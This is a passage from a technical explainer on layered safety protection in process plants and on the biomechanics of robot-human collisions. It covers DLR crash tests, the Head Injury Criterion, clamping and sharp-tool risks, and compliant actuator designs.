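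Using different kinds of equipment helps against some of these faults, since two makes of valve are unlikely to have the same design error. It does less against poor maintenance. At Buncefield the gauge and the switch were different devices, but the people responsible for the site had not made sure that either worked. CCPS also requires a layer to be independent of the event that starts the accident, so an alarm that took its reading from the stuck gauge would not have counted as a layer.

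Test timing can also make layers more likely to fail together, even if they share no fault. If engineers test two layers on the same day, both are most likely to have a hidden fault just before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand give a failure probability of (λτ)²/3 for such a pair, which is a third higher than the (λτ)²/4 obtained by multiplying the two layers' average failure probabilities. Testing the layers at different times reduces this effect.

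### Testing, repairs and false trips

A test can miss faults if it does not resemble a real demand. On one facility in Hauge and colleagues' study, all the emergency shutdown valves on the risers (the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed) closed properly under normal pressure. They did not close at low pressure, when they would have been needed, because of oxidised gaskets and a damaged spring. The 61508 Association gives another example, in which testers operate and time a valve but do not check it for internal leaks. This test finds about 85% of the hidden faults, and the rest can remain until someone overhauls or replaces the valve.

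Repairs also leave gaps in protection if the plant keeps running. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of components that each have, on average, one hidden failure per million hours. Hidden faults give the pair a failure probability of about 0.000026. If every repair takes a month and the plant keeps running with both components switched off, the repairs add 0.00146, more than fifty times as much.

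All this work must continue for as long as the hazard exists, which may be decades. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, warns that several layers of protection can make people complacent and that controls erode over time, as they did at Bhopal. A calculation from the year the plant opened will no longer be accurate if the owner has since cut the maintenance budget.

Layers also fail by acting when nothing is wrong. Ottermo and colleagues estimate two "safe" failures per million hours for each shutdown valve, a category that includes valves closing for no reason. A plant with a hundred valves should therefore expect nearly two such failures a year. A false trip interrupts production, and restarting a plant has its own dangers. Operators who have seen many false trips may also be tempted to bypass the system, leaving it unable to act when it is needed.

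Designers can reduce false trips by making sensors vote. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, one faulty sensor is enough to shut it down. If two out of three must agree, a single false reading does not trip the plant. However, the three voting sensors are three times as likely to miss a real demand as the pair, assuming that sensors fail independently.

### Unforeseen demands and deliberate attack

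A layer can work as specified and still fail to prevent an accident, as the rupture disc at T2 Laboratories did when it opened too late. Similarly, a high-level switch does nothing about a tank that leaks at the bottom. LOPA can miss such failures because it starts from a list of scenarios. If nobody has thought of a scenario, the analysis assigns it no frequency and no layers, and omitting it lowers the calculated risk.

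The probability of failure on demand is also calculated on the assumption that faults and demands coincide only by chance. An attacker can disable the trip and then cause the condition it was meant to stop. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. CCPS lists access security as a core attribute of a protection layer, but failure rates from maintenance records do not show how likely an attack is to succeed.

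### Simple reflexes beneath complex planners

Robots can have a similar arrangement, with a simple reflex underneath a more complex program. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a layered control system he had built for a mobile robot. The lowest layer used sonar to prevent collisions, stopping the robot when something was directly ahead and moving it away from anything that came too close. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third picked distant places to explore.

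Many robots of the time built a model of their surroundings, made a plan and only then moved, so a failure at any stage could stop them from doing anything useful. Brooks gave his lowest layer its own path from the sensors to the motors, so it could keep working if the layers above it failed or were slow. He later co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Create 3.

Brooks aimed mainly for capable behaviour and let higher layers suppress the output of lower ones. A protective reflex needs the opposite priority. It must be able to overrule the planner, and the planner should not be able to switch it off.

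Such a reflex is easier to check because it is simple. Engineers can test a rule such as "stop if anything is closer than half a metre" over the whole range of its sensor, but they cannot test a planner on every scene its cameras might record. The reflex can also be faster, which matters because a robot moving at one metre per second travels ten centimetres for every tenth of a second it spends computing. Engineers can also change the planner without affecting the reflex, provided the two do not share a processor, sensor or power supply.

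IEC 61508 can require less redundancy for simpler components. As NTNU explains, a component is "type A" if engineers know how it can fail, can fully determine its behaviour when it does, and have enough failure data. All other components are "type B", which often includes sensors with built-in computing. If 85% of a component's failures are either safe or detected automatically, it can reach SIL 2 alone if it is type A, but if it is type B it needs a second channel so that one can fail without disabling the function.

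However, a simple reflex cannot tell a child from a curtain, so it will stop for both. It also protects only where its sensors can detect something. In a busy corridor a robot may need its reflex many times a day, so a yearly test would come far too late, and the relevant measure is dangerous failures per hour.

### The case for active layers

The main argument for active layers is that many hazards, like the petrol at Buncefield, are useful. Even where a physical limit is possible, it may be impractical. Ellis discusses a vessel whose contents could overheat and burst it. Designers usually build such a vessel for its normal pressure and add a temperature trip and a relief system. Ellis generally prefers to make the walls thick enough for the highest credible pressure, but he concedes that the extra steel may not be cost-effective for large storage vessels.

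Supporters of active layers can also point to measured failure rates. Ottermo and colleagues' handbook draws on more than three billion operating hours of equipment on oil and gas facilities. Its records for 1,846 shutdown valves at ten facilities give an average rate of 2.1 to 2.6 hidden failures per million hours (90% confidence interval), though rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 6.9. An owner can use these figures to decide whether another valve or more frequent testing is worth the cost, but no comparable record exists for a new robot reflex.

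Active layers are also easier to improve after construction. An owner who finds that a trip is too unreliable can add a sensor, replace a valve or change the program without rebuilding the plant. Hauge and colleagues list flexibility and the ability to report the state of their own parts among these systems' advantages. They also observe that oil companies increasingly install special trips to compensate for designs that are not inherently safe, for example where pressure could exceed what a pipeline can withstand. But upgrades can introduce new faults. In the same study, two shutdown valves failed to close because someone had mounted their solenoid valves incorrectly while modifying the controls.

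## Mass, speed and injury when a robot hits a person

Much of the danger from a robot arm comes from its motion, and designers can reduce that danger by making the arm lighter or slower. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had built a 14 kg arm to work next to people. To find out how much safer the low weight made it, DLR researchers Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, compared it with industrial robots weighing up to 2,350 kg. They were surprised to find that a robot's weight made little difference to the head injury they measured, as long as the person could move away. If the person was trapped against a wall, the robot's weight could determine whether they survived.

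### Peak force in a collision

The DLR researchers explain this with a simple model, in which the robot and the head are two masses joined by a spring that represents the skin and bone at the point of contact. The model uses the robot's effective mass, which is the mass a person feels at the point and in the direction of impact, including the inertia of the motors as felt through the gears. In the tests, the 14 kg arm had an effective mass of about 4 kg, and the 2,350 kg robot had one of 1,870 kg.

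Suppose a robot of effective mass M_R hits a stationary head of mass M_H at speed v. The spring, of stiffness K, compresses until the robot and the head are moving at the same speed. By then the energy of their relative motion, ½μv² with μ = M_R M_H / (M_R + M_H), has gone into the spring. A spring compressed by a distance x holds ½Kx², so x = v√(μ/K). The force is Kx, which gives a peak of

F = v √(K M_R M_H / (M_R + M_H))

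Doubling the speed doubles the force, but doubling the robot's mass has less effect, especially if the robot is already heavy. Once M_R is much larger than M_H, the force levels off at v√(K M_H), which does not depend on the robot's mass. For a 4 kg head, an effective robot mass of 17 kg produces 90% of that maximum. Haddadin and colleagues compare a blow from an infinitely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed.

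For the upper jaw, one of the weaker bones of the face, they used a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per metre and a fracture force of 660 newtons. The forces below are calculated rather than measured, using that stiffness and a 4 kg head in the formula.

| Robot's effective mass | Force at 1 m/s | Force at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg (the 14 kg arm) | 450 N | 890 N |
| 12 kg (a 54 kg robot) | 550 N | 1,100 N |
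| 67 kg (a 235 kg robot) | 610 N | 1,230 N |
| 1,870 kg (a 2,350 kg robot) | 630 N | 1,260 N |
| Unlimited | 630 N | 1,260 N |

At 1 m/s none of the robots would break the jaw, and at 2 m/s all of them would. The light arm reaches the fracture force of 660 N at about 1.5 m/s, and the heaviest robot reaches it at just over 1 m/s. The heaviest robot's effective mass is more than 460 times the light arm's, but its safe speed is only about 0.4 m/s lower.

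Making a light robot even lighter helps, but less than slowing it down by the same factor. Cutting its effective mass from 4 kg to 1 kg would reduce the impact force by 37%, while cutting its speed to a quarter would reduce the force by 75%.

The model treats the head as free of the neck and torso, which is roughly true for the few milliseconds that a hard blow lasts. It also assumes that tissue is as stiff at first touch as it is under load, which exaggerates the force. The stiffness the DLR researchers assumed for the forehead implies that a 10-joule blow would fracture it, yet in drop tests cadaver heads usually did not fracture below 50 joules. The researchers consider their limits conservative by about a factor of two. They also warn that the data on bone strength vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people.

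### The crash tests and the Head Injury Criterion

To measure injury to the brain, the researchers borrowed the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) from the car industry. It depends on the head's acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), and on how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times that give the highest value, and in the DLR tests they could be at most 36 milliseconds apart. The exponent makes a short, violent jolt count for more than a long, mild one. In the European car-safety ratings, a HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury, and 1,000 to a 20% chance. "Serious" means at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from no injury to death.

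The exponent also magnifies errors in the acceleration. According to Haddadin and colleagues, two 2004 papers on safe robot arms entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. This makes the HIC about 300 times too high.

The DLR team first drove its light arm into a standard crash-test dummy at the test centre of the German Automobile Club, at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. Every measure of head, neck and chest injury fell in the lowest quarter of the best rating band. The arm then hit a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s, its top speed, and in the head at up to 1.5 m/s. The team had programmed the arm to keep moving after contact, and the volunteer was not injured. One uninjured volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the result agrees with the dummy tests.

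The arm's automatic reactions could not have made these impacts less severe, because its motors were too slow to remove the energy in time. In simulation, more flexible joints did not reduce the force on the head either.

For the industrial robots, which weighed 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, the team used a simplified head because tests at a certified facility were expensive. The two heavier robots produced nearly the same HIC, as expected from the formula. The 54 kg robot produced a lower HIC than the 14 kg arm because its tool sat on a flange that broke away on impact, so only 1.4 kg took part in the collision. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the probability of serious head injury was at most about 0.15%. For the largest robot, HIC was 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s, and the corresponding probabilities of serious head injury were 1.2% and 3.6%.

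These last two results also show how steeply the HIC depends on speed. In the two-mass model, peak acceleration is proportional to speed and the duration of the blow stays the same, so the HIC should grow as v^2.5. Raising the speed from 2.9 to 3.7 m/s should therefore multiply the HIC by 1.84, and the measured values differ by a factor of 1.82.

However, a low HIC does not mean a robot is safe. Car crash tests usually begin at around 10 m/s, and the criterion mainly separates life-threatening injuries from milder ones. It does not account for broken facial bones, although the contact forces in the DLR tests were high enough to cause them. In the team's simulations, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s could break every facial bone they examined except the forehead. In *Head injury criterion*, a commentary on how roboticists were using the index, Gao and Wampler (2009) also stress that designers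 must consider many other factors before calling a robot safe around people.

The claim that mass matters little holds less well for the chest. *The "DLR Crash Report"*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, describes follow-up tests of the two heavier robots on certified dummies. The tests confirmed that the HIC levels off, but above 4 m/s both robots compressed the chest to a potentially lethal degree, even with nothing behind the dummy. At 2 m/s, the heaviest robot had already moved from the "very low" to the "low" injury band. The blow to the chest lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head, because the chest is softer and the torso takes longer to move away.

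This is consistent with the formula, in which force reaches 90% of its maximum when the robot is about 4.3 times as heavy as the body part it hits. If the collision involves 40 kg of the torso, that robot weighs about 170 kg, so reducing a robot's mass protects the chest over a much wider range of robot masses than it protects the head.

The team did not measure what happens when the person falls and hits the floor, which may be the worst part of a collision with a heavy robot. It also left the limbs, the spine, and side and rear impacts to later work. The dummy's neck is much stiffer than a human one, so the low neck loads found at speeds up to 2 m/s are less certain than the head results.

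### Clamped contact

Mass becomes far more important in clamped contact, where the body part cannot move away. A head against a wall behaves as if M_H were infinite, and the formula becomes

F = v √(K M_R)

A free head only has to reach the robot's speed, whereas a clamped head has to absorb the robot's kinetic energy until the robot stops. That energy has no upper limit as the robot gets heavier. At 2 m/s, it is 8 joules for an effective mass of 4 kg and 3,740 joules for one of 1,870 kg.

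The DLR researchers simulated robots hitting a clamped person at 2 m/s, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact. The chest figures come from an earlier conference paper, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger.

| Robot | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead | Chest compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg arm | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN | 14 mm |
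| 54 kg robot | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN | 31 mm |
| 235 kg robot | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN | about 66 mm |
| 2,350 kg robot | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN | 228 to 245 mm |

The heaviest robot hits a clamped forehead about 25 times as hard as the light arm, while for a free head the formula gives a difference of only 41%. It would also compress the chest by roughly the chest's full depth. At this speed, all four robots would break the upper jaw, and all except the light arm would break the forehead. At 1 m/s the light arm puts 0.6 kN on the jaw, just below the fracture force.

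Clamping is also common. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, in which most robot injuries involved a trapped body part. An obstacle can increase the force on a person even without pinning them completely. In the follow-up tests, raising a barrier behind the dummy from 80 to 160 mm nearly doubled the compression force on its neck, from 670 to 1,296 N.

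The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work next to people if it met any one of three conditions: a tool speed of at most 0.25 m/s, a power of at most 80 watts or a static force of at most 150 N. The DLR researchers called these limits unnecessarily restrictive. They were probably right for free, blunt impacts, since even an infinitely heavy robot moving at 0.25 m/s would exert only about 160 N on the jaw. But if the 2,350 kg robot coasted into a clamped jaw at that speed without braking, the force could reach 3,400 N, five times what the bone can bear. The researchers saw the speed limit as a way to give people time to avoid contact, but a person with a wall behind them may be unable to move away.

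### The nearly outstretched arm

Even a light arm can crush someone slowly when it is almost straight. Its leverage then resembles that of a scissor jack, in which a large movement of the handle raises the car by a small amount and with great force. For an arm with two equal links, the elbow motor pushes the hand outwards with a force of

F = τ / (L sin(θ/2))

where τ is the motor's torque, L the length of each link and θ the angle by which the elbow is bent from straight. With half-metre links and a torque of 100 newton-metres, the arm pushes with about 280 N when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees and about 2,300 N when it is bent by 10. As the angle approaches zero, the theoretical force becomes infinite. The arm's mass does not appear in the formula, and the hand moves so slowly that the HIC would register almost nothing.

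Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a rigid version of their arm could break a clamped upper jaw if contact began up to 27 cm before the arm was fully extended. Collision detection reduced this distance to about 2 cm. When the team tested the real arm on a clamped dummy, neither the head nor the chest exceeded its tolerance. If contact began close to full extension, the chest compressed enough to let the arm pass. If it began earlier, a safety stop halted the arm when the joints exceeded their maximum torque. The greatest chest compression was 12 mm, more than twice that measured when the arm hit an unclamped dummy.

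The test is reassuring about this arm, but the safety stop is an active layer, so it protects people only if it works. A mechanical stop that kept the elbow from straightening would be a physical limit, and the researchers say that avoiding the outstretched position would have little downside in most applications.

### Sharp tools

All these results assume that the robot is blunt, but many useful tools are sharp. A knife concentrates force on so small an area that it can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface. Haddadin and colleagues cite average stabbing forces from the forensic literature of 76.5 N to penetrate bare skin and 173.2 N for skin under three layers of clothing. The static force of 150 N in the 2006 standard is about twice the figure for bare skin.

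A light arm can exceed it too. The DLR arm can lift about its own weight, which requires a force of roughly 140 N. If the arm is holding a knife, that force is enough to cut someone even if the arm has not built up speed.

*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011), by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, tested injuries from sharp tools held by a robot. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, the researchers fitted the 14 kg arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver, and made it stab a block of silicone and the leg of a dead pig. With the arm's collision reflex switched off, the kitchen knife went 35 mm into the silicone at only 0.25 m/s, and some of the wounds in the tests could have been lethal in a person. The reflex has time to help because a stab takes longer than a blunt blow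 to the head.

Inherent safety in this case would mean giving the robot a blunter tool or no tool at all. A sheath that covers the blade whenever the robot is not cutting is a passive safeguard, though someone or something has to put it on.

### What each limit covers

Designers can limit a robot's ability to injure people by changing its mass, speed or motors, but each choice leaves different dangers.

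| Physical limit | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Low effective mass | The force of a clamped blow, and to a lesser extent of a free one | Slow crushing by a nearly straight arm; stabs and cuts |
| Low top speed | The force of any blow, in proportion to speed | Slow crushing; knives; heavy robots that trap someone |
| Weak motors | How hard the robot can press on a trapped person | The momentum of an arm that is already moving; the leverage of a straight arm |

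Most robot arms can move faster than their owners allow near people. The lower speed is a software limit, so it does not belong in this table.

None of the three changes the robot's shape. Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, modelled the stress on the skin of the head. The stress levelled off as robot mass increased, as the force does, but it rose sharply when the robot's surface had a radius of curvature well below 10 cm. A soft covering reduced the stress if it was thick enough not to be squashed flat. Padding is therefore a good passive safeguard against blunt blows, but it doesn't protect against a blade that sticks out of it.

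Recent research has focused on such differences in shape, and on pain. ISO/TS 15066 is ISO's specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes most of its contact limits as preliminary because they rest on unverified figures from the literature. Researchers have measured pain thresholds at 28 points on the body in 112 people. The survey also cites impact thresholds for the shoulder muscle of about 168 N with a wedge and 272 N with a cylinder.

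In the method that *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reviews, the permitted speed is also proportional to the contact area, so a robot touching someone with a tenth of the area would have to move at a tenth of the speed, all else being equal. The review also describes newer studies that distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain a person can tolerate. Standards writers have to choose one of these as the limit, and both are far stricter than the DLR team's limit, which was broken bones.

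The thresholds in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 come from blunt impacts, so they are of little help for edges. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, therefore swung a wedge, an edge and a thin metal sheet at pigs' feet, which stood in for human hands. The 1,080 glancing blows, at 1 to 2 m/s and roughly 0.7 to 19 joules, caused 107 skin cuts and seven tendon injuries. Blows at 70 degrees caused 80 of the cuts, and blows at 45 degrees caused the other 27. Perpendicular blows in earlier tests did more damage, so limits based on those tests will usually be conservative for glancing contact with a free hand. The exact thresholds are uncertain, however, because pig skin can be thicker than the skin on the back of a human hand.

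The Munich team expresses its thresholds as kinetic energy, ½mv², because a robot's controller can calculate and limit it while the robot moves. Designers could also use the thresholds to choose an arm too light and slow to exceed them, but an arm that stays below the thresholds for sharp edges might be too weak to be useful.

There is even less guidance for robot hands. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no standard for the pinching and crushing that a multi-fingered hand can do. The fingers are already light, so making them lighter would achieve little. How badly they hurt someone depends mainly on how hard the motors can make them squeeze and what they are holding.

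## Series elastic and variable stiffness actuators

A large part of a robot arm's effective mass can come from its motors, even if they are small. Electric motors deliver the most power at high speed, so designers add a gearbox that trades speed for torque. If the gearbox reduces the speed by a factor of N, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) turns N times as fast as the joint. Anyone who stops the arm also has to stop the rotor, and feels its inertia multiplied by N², which is 4,356 for a 66:1 gearbox.

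A spring between the gearbox and the arm can keep most of this inertia out of a short collision. Gill Pratt and his student Matt Williamson developed this design, which they called a series elastic actuator, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, as Pratt recalls in Machine Design's *Exclusive interview Gill Pratt on how compliant actuators revolutionized robotics*. At the time, most robot designers made the connection between motor and arm as stiff as possible, because a stiff arm is easier to position precisely.

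### A spring behind the gearbox

The spring also measures force. If the motor's side of the spring is at position x_m and the arm's side at x_l, the force on the arm is

F = K(x_m − x_l)

where K is the stiffness of the spring. The controller measures how far the spring has deflected and turns the motor until the deflection corresponds to the desired force. Without a spring, force is hard to control through gears because their friction varies and can make them stick. Position is much easier to control, and the spring converts one problem into the other.

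Pratt and Williamson's test actuator had a 25-watt motor, a 66:1 gearbox and a steel spring with a stiffness of 34 newton-metres per radian. Strain gauges on the spring measured its twist. The motor's inertia at the joint was 0.02 kg m², so the motor would oscillate on the spring at √(34/0.02) ≈ 41 radians per second, or roughly 7 cycles per second.

If the arm hits a person's head and stops immediately, the rotor keeps turning and winds up the spring. Without further torque from the motor, the rotor takes a quarter of an oscillation cycle, or 38 milliseconds, to stop. A hard blow to the head lasts only 6 to 10 milliseconds. After 8 milliseconds, the rotor has transferred only about 10% of its energy to the spring, so nearly all of the impact comes from the arm itself.

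The spring slows the motor's effect on the arm in the same way. To apply a rapidly alternating force to something that does not move, the motor must wind the spring back and forth. At twice the natural frequency of the motor and spring, the motor must produce three times the force that reaches the load, and at three times the natural frequency, eight times. Pratt and Williamson accepted this because walking and handling objects rarely require such fast changes of force. They intended the actuator for the arms of Cog, a humanoid robot, and for a small planetary rover. NASA later used series elastic actuators in its Valkyrie humanoid, partly to protect the robot and its surroundings in unexpected collisions.

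Only part of this protection is a physical limit. The spring decouples the rotor from a fast impact regardless of what the software commands, but controlling the force requires a working strain gauge and controller. If the gauge wrongly reads zero, the motor may keep pushing harder.

### The fastest safe movement

A safe arm must also be fast enough to be useful. In 2004, engineers at the University of Pisa therefore calculated how fast an arm could work without exceeding a chosen limit on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), and how a spring would change that speed.

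They began with a rigid arm of effective mass M_R that hits a stationary head of mass M_H at speed v, through a soft cover of stiffness K. If the cover behaves like a perfect spring, the contact lasts T = π√(μ/K), where μ = M_R M_H / (M_R + M_H). The head leaves at speed u = 2vM_R / (M_R + M_H), so its average acceleration is u/T. Putting this into the criterion gives

HIC = T(u/T)^2.5 = 2(2/π)^1.5 × (K/M_H)^0.75 × (M_R/(M_R + M_H))^1.75 × v^2.5

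If β stands for everything in this formula except the speed, the highest permitted speed is

v_safe = (HIC_max/β)^0.4

The Pisa engineers set the limit at a HIC of 100. In their example, the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of only 0.1 kg, but the motor adds 1.2 kg. With a cover stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and a 4 kg head, the permitted speed is about 2 m/s.

A spring in the joint lets the head feel only part of the motor's 1.2 kg. The engineers estimated that part as K_s/(K_s + 3,000), where K_s is the spring's stiffness in newtons per metre, and chose the constant 3,000 to match their simulations. The formulas then give these speeds:

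| Stiffness of the joint's spring | Effective mass | Permitted speed as first calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 1.3 kg | 2.0 m/s |
| 3,000 N/m | 0.7 kg | 2.8 m/s |
| 300 N/m | 0.21 kg | 6.0 m/s |
| Close to zero | 0.1 kg | 9.9 m/s |

This seems to favour the softest spring, but an arm on a very soft spring responds slowly and wobbles when it stops. The engineers therefore looked for the shortest time in which an arm could move between two points and come to rest without exceeding v_safe or the motor's maximum torque. They assumed the best possible controller so that the comparison would depend only on the mechanism. They called the problem the "safe brachistochrone", after the classic puzzle of finding the curve along which a ball rolls from one point to a lower one in the least time.

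For a rigid arm the best movement is simple. The motor accelerates as hard as it can to v_safe, lets the arm coast at that speed, and then brakes as hard as it can. If the maximum acceleration is a and the distance d is long enough for the arm to reach v_safe, the movement takes

t = d/v_safe + v_safe/a

An arm accelerating and braking at 10 m/s² would cover one metre in 0.7 seconds with a speed limit of 2 m/s, and in 1.1 seconds with a limit of 1 m/s.

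With a spring in the joint, the engineers had to solve the problem numerically, and they found that an intermediate stiffness was best. The permitted speed is low when the joint is very stiff, because in a collision the head would feel most of the motor's inertia. A very soft joint raises the permitted speed, but the arm can't take full advantage of it because the motor has to accelerate and stop the arm through the spring. The best stiffness depends on the masses and the motor, so it has to be worked out for each arm.

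### Paired motors and adjustable springs

Two designs, both more complicated, were expected to recover some of the lost speed. In one, researchers at Stanford University gave each joint two motors. A large one at the base supplied most of the torque through a spring, and a small one at the joint made fast corrections. If the arm hits a person's head, the head takes the impact of the arm and the small motor's rotor, while the spring isolates it from the large rotor. In the Pisa calculations, this design was faster than a single motor with a soft spring, but with a stiff spring the second motor made almost no difference.

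Shin, Sardellitti and colleagues, in *Design and Control of a Bio-Inspired Human-Friendly Robot*, describe a successor in which air-filled artificial muscles replace the large motors. On a test rig with one joint, the muscles could follow changes in force up to 6 times a second alone and up to 26 times a second with the small motor's help. The team calculated a maximum effective mass of 0.98 kg for the new arm in one pose. In the same pose, the effective mass was 2.11 kg for an average American man's arm, 3.51 kg for the arm with paired motors, and 24.88 kg for the PUMA 560, a conventional robot arm.

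An arm can also be light because it is weak, so Shin and colleagues divided these masses by the load each arm can carry. The result was 1.15 kg per newton for the conventional PUMA arm, 0.058 for the paired-motor arm and 0.032 for the air-muscle arm. The paired motors therefore improved on the PUMA about twentyfold, and the air muscles improved on the paired motors by less than a factor of two.

The Pisa engineers preferred a variable stiffness actuator, which lets the controller change the joint's stiffness during a movement. A stiff joint helps the arm start promptly and stop without wobbling at the slow beginning and end of the movement. In the fast middle part, a soft joint reduces how much of the motor's inertia acts on anyone the arm hits.

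A joint can vary its stiffness with two motors that pull against each other through springs, much as the biceps and triceps pull on the elbow. The joint turns when one motor pulls harder than the other. If both pull harder by the same amount, the joint stays where it is but becomes stiffer. This works only with springs that stiffen as they stretch, because with ordinary linear springs the joint's stiffness is the same however hard the motors pull.

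A small range of stiffness brings little benefit. In the Pisa calculations, the adjustable joint beat paired motors only if its stiffness could vary by at least 50% either side of the middle value, a threefold range from softest to stiffest. A pair of cone-shaped springs allowed only 20%. Air muscles reached 80%, a ninefold range, but they respond slowly and need compressed air. The Pisa engineers acknowledged that a real mechanism would do worse than their calculations, because its stiffness takes time to change.

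In *Optimal Mechanical/Control Design for Safe and Fast Robotics*, Tonietti, Schiavi and Bicchi of the same group later tested a joint with electric motors and adjustable stiffness. They swung a lightweight link into an accelerometer at different speeds and stiffnesses, and the injury index rose with both. They then programmed the joint to stay stiff up to the speed at which the index would reach 75, and to soften as it moved faster. In these tests the index stayed within that limit, but it exceeded the limit when the joint stayed stiff.

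### The unit error

The graphs in that paper give HIC in m^2.5/s⁴, which results from entering acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. The two 2004 papers with this mistake came from Pisa and Stanford. Haddadin and colleagues trace the first correction to their own work of 2007, the year Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger published *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*. Researchers from Pisa and Stanford published corrections in 2008.

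The mistake multiplied HIC by 9.81^2.5, or about 300, so the limit of 75 in the Pisa tests was really about 0.25. The permitted speed scales with HIC to the power of 0.4, so it was too low by a factor of 9.81. With the correct units, the speeds in the table above range from about 19 m/s for the rigid arm to 97 m/s for the softest. The largest industrial robot in the DLR tests reached only 3.7 m/s, so a HIC limit of 100 would not restrict an arm like the one in the Pisa example.

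This does not make 19 m/s safe. At that speed, the formula gives a compression of 27 cm for the soft cover. A real cover would be squashed flat long before reaching that depth, and the head would hit the hard arm underneath.

Other injuries also set much lower speed limits. With the DLR team's values for the upper jaw and no cover, the rigid arm in the Pisa example could break the upper jaw of a person who is free to move at about 2.1 m/s. That is close to the limit the Pisa engineers first calculated, though only by coincidence.

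The trade-off between speed and stiffness therefore remains, but reducing stiffness raises the permitted speed by less than the HIC formula predicts. Under that formula, removing all of the motor's inertia raises the permitted speed by a factor of five. The factor is about 3.2 if the limit is a fracture force, and 3.6 if it is a fixed kinetic energy, the measure the Munich researchers used for their injury thresholds in 2026. Under either of these limits, the best stiffness would differ from the one the Pisa engineers found, and finding it would require repeating the minimum-time calculation.

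### The DLR objection

The correction left open whether a softer joint makes a blow to the head gentler, but Haddadin and colleagues argue that it does not for their 14 kg arm. The arm's gears and torque sensors already flex slightly. When it hit the dummy's head at 2 m/s, the contact force had almost finished peaking before the torque in the joint began to rise. The motor already acted too late to make the blow worse, so a softer joint could not make it gentler.

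To check this, the team simulated the collision with three joint stiffnesses, the arm's own and two lower ones. The HIC was 28.8 each time. The softer springs only spread the joint torque over a longer time and lowered its peak. The simulation was one-dimensional, but the team based its head model on real impact data, and the timing agrees with what the sensors recorded.

The disagreement with Pisa comes largely from how long the contact lasts. In the Pisa example, a blow from the rigid arm with its soft cover lasts about 44 milliseconds, long enough for the motor's inertia to contribute to the impact. A blow from an uncovered arm to a hard skull ends much sooner. Padding reduces the force of a blow but prolongs the contact, so a softer joint may be more useful on a padded arm than on a bare one.

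The DLR researchers also point out that a spring can make an arm faster. If a motor starts turning at a steady speed and pulls a light arm along through a spring, the arm first lags behind, then catches up and overshoots. Without friction, its speed peaks at twice the motor's. A well-chosen back-and-forth movement can store even more energy in the spring and then release it, as a person does when throwing a ball. Doubling the speed doubles the force of a blow and multiplies the HIC by 5.7.

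For this reason, the researchers consider a soft joint potentially more dangerous than a stiff one in the worst case, where the robot moves at full speed. They conclude that a very soft joint needs additional control and planning to make fast movements safe. This brings back the reliance on software that the spring, as an inherent safety measure, was supposed to reduce. A mechanical stop that limited how far the spring could stretch would also limit the energy it could store, but it would make the joint stiff again at the end of its travel.

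### Where softer joints help

The DLR team limits this objection to hard contact and to robot arms at least as heavy as its own, with joints that already flex. A very stiff, heavy industrial robot lacks such joints, so a spring could still decouple its motors from a collision. Contact with soft parts of the body, such as the upper arm, lasts longer, so softer joints might reduce the force of impact even for the DLR robot.

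Springs also protect the robot. In impacts at 1 m/s and above, the torque in the DLR arm's joints exceeded the specified maximum for several milliseconds. The torque peaks later than the force on the head, so a softer joint can reduce the peak torque even though it does not protect the person. The alternatives are a lower speed or a fast collision reflex, which can also act before the torque peaks. A robot that survives its collisions is cheaper to run, which may explain the appeal of springs at least as well as human safety does.

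A spring alone offers little protection against slow crushing. If the motor keeps turning, the spring compresses until it transmits the motor's full torque. But it slows the rise in force, which gives a collision reflex more time to react.

### An arm designed to be safe without collision detection

The BioRob arm, developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has very light links and weak motors that drive its four joints through cables with built-in springs. Two of the motors sit in the first link, near the base, and the other two act as a counterweight in the second. The arm weighs 4 kg and can carry 2 kg. In three of the four joints, the motor's inertia reflected through the gears is greater than that of the link it drives, so a spring isolates more inertia than it would in an arm with heavy links.

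In *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction for a Series Elastic, Tendon-Driven Robot Arm*, Lens and von Stryk (2012) calculated the worst collision and clamping they could expect without collision detection. The arm's effective mass was below 0.4 kg except in nearly outstretched poses. They then drove the arm into a force plate at 1.23 m/s, again without collision detection. The plate measured a peak force of 178.5 N, close to the 168 N their formula predicted.

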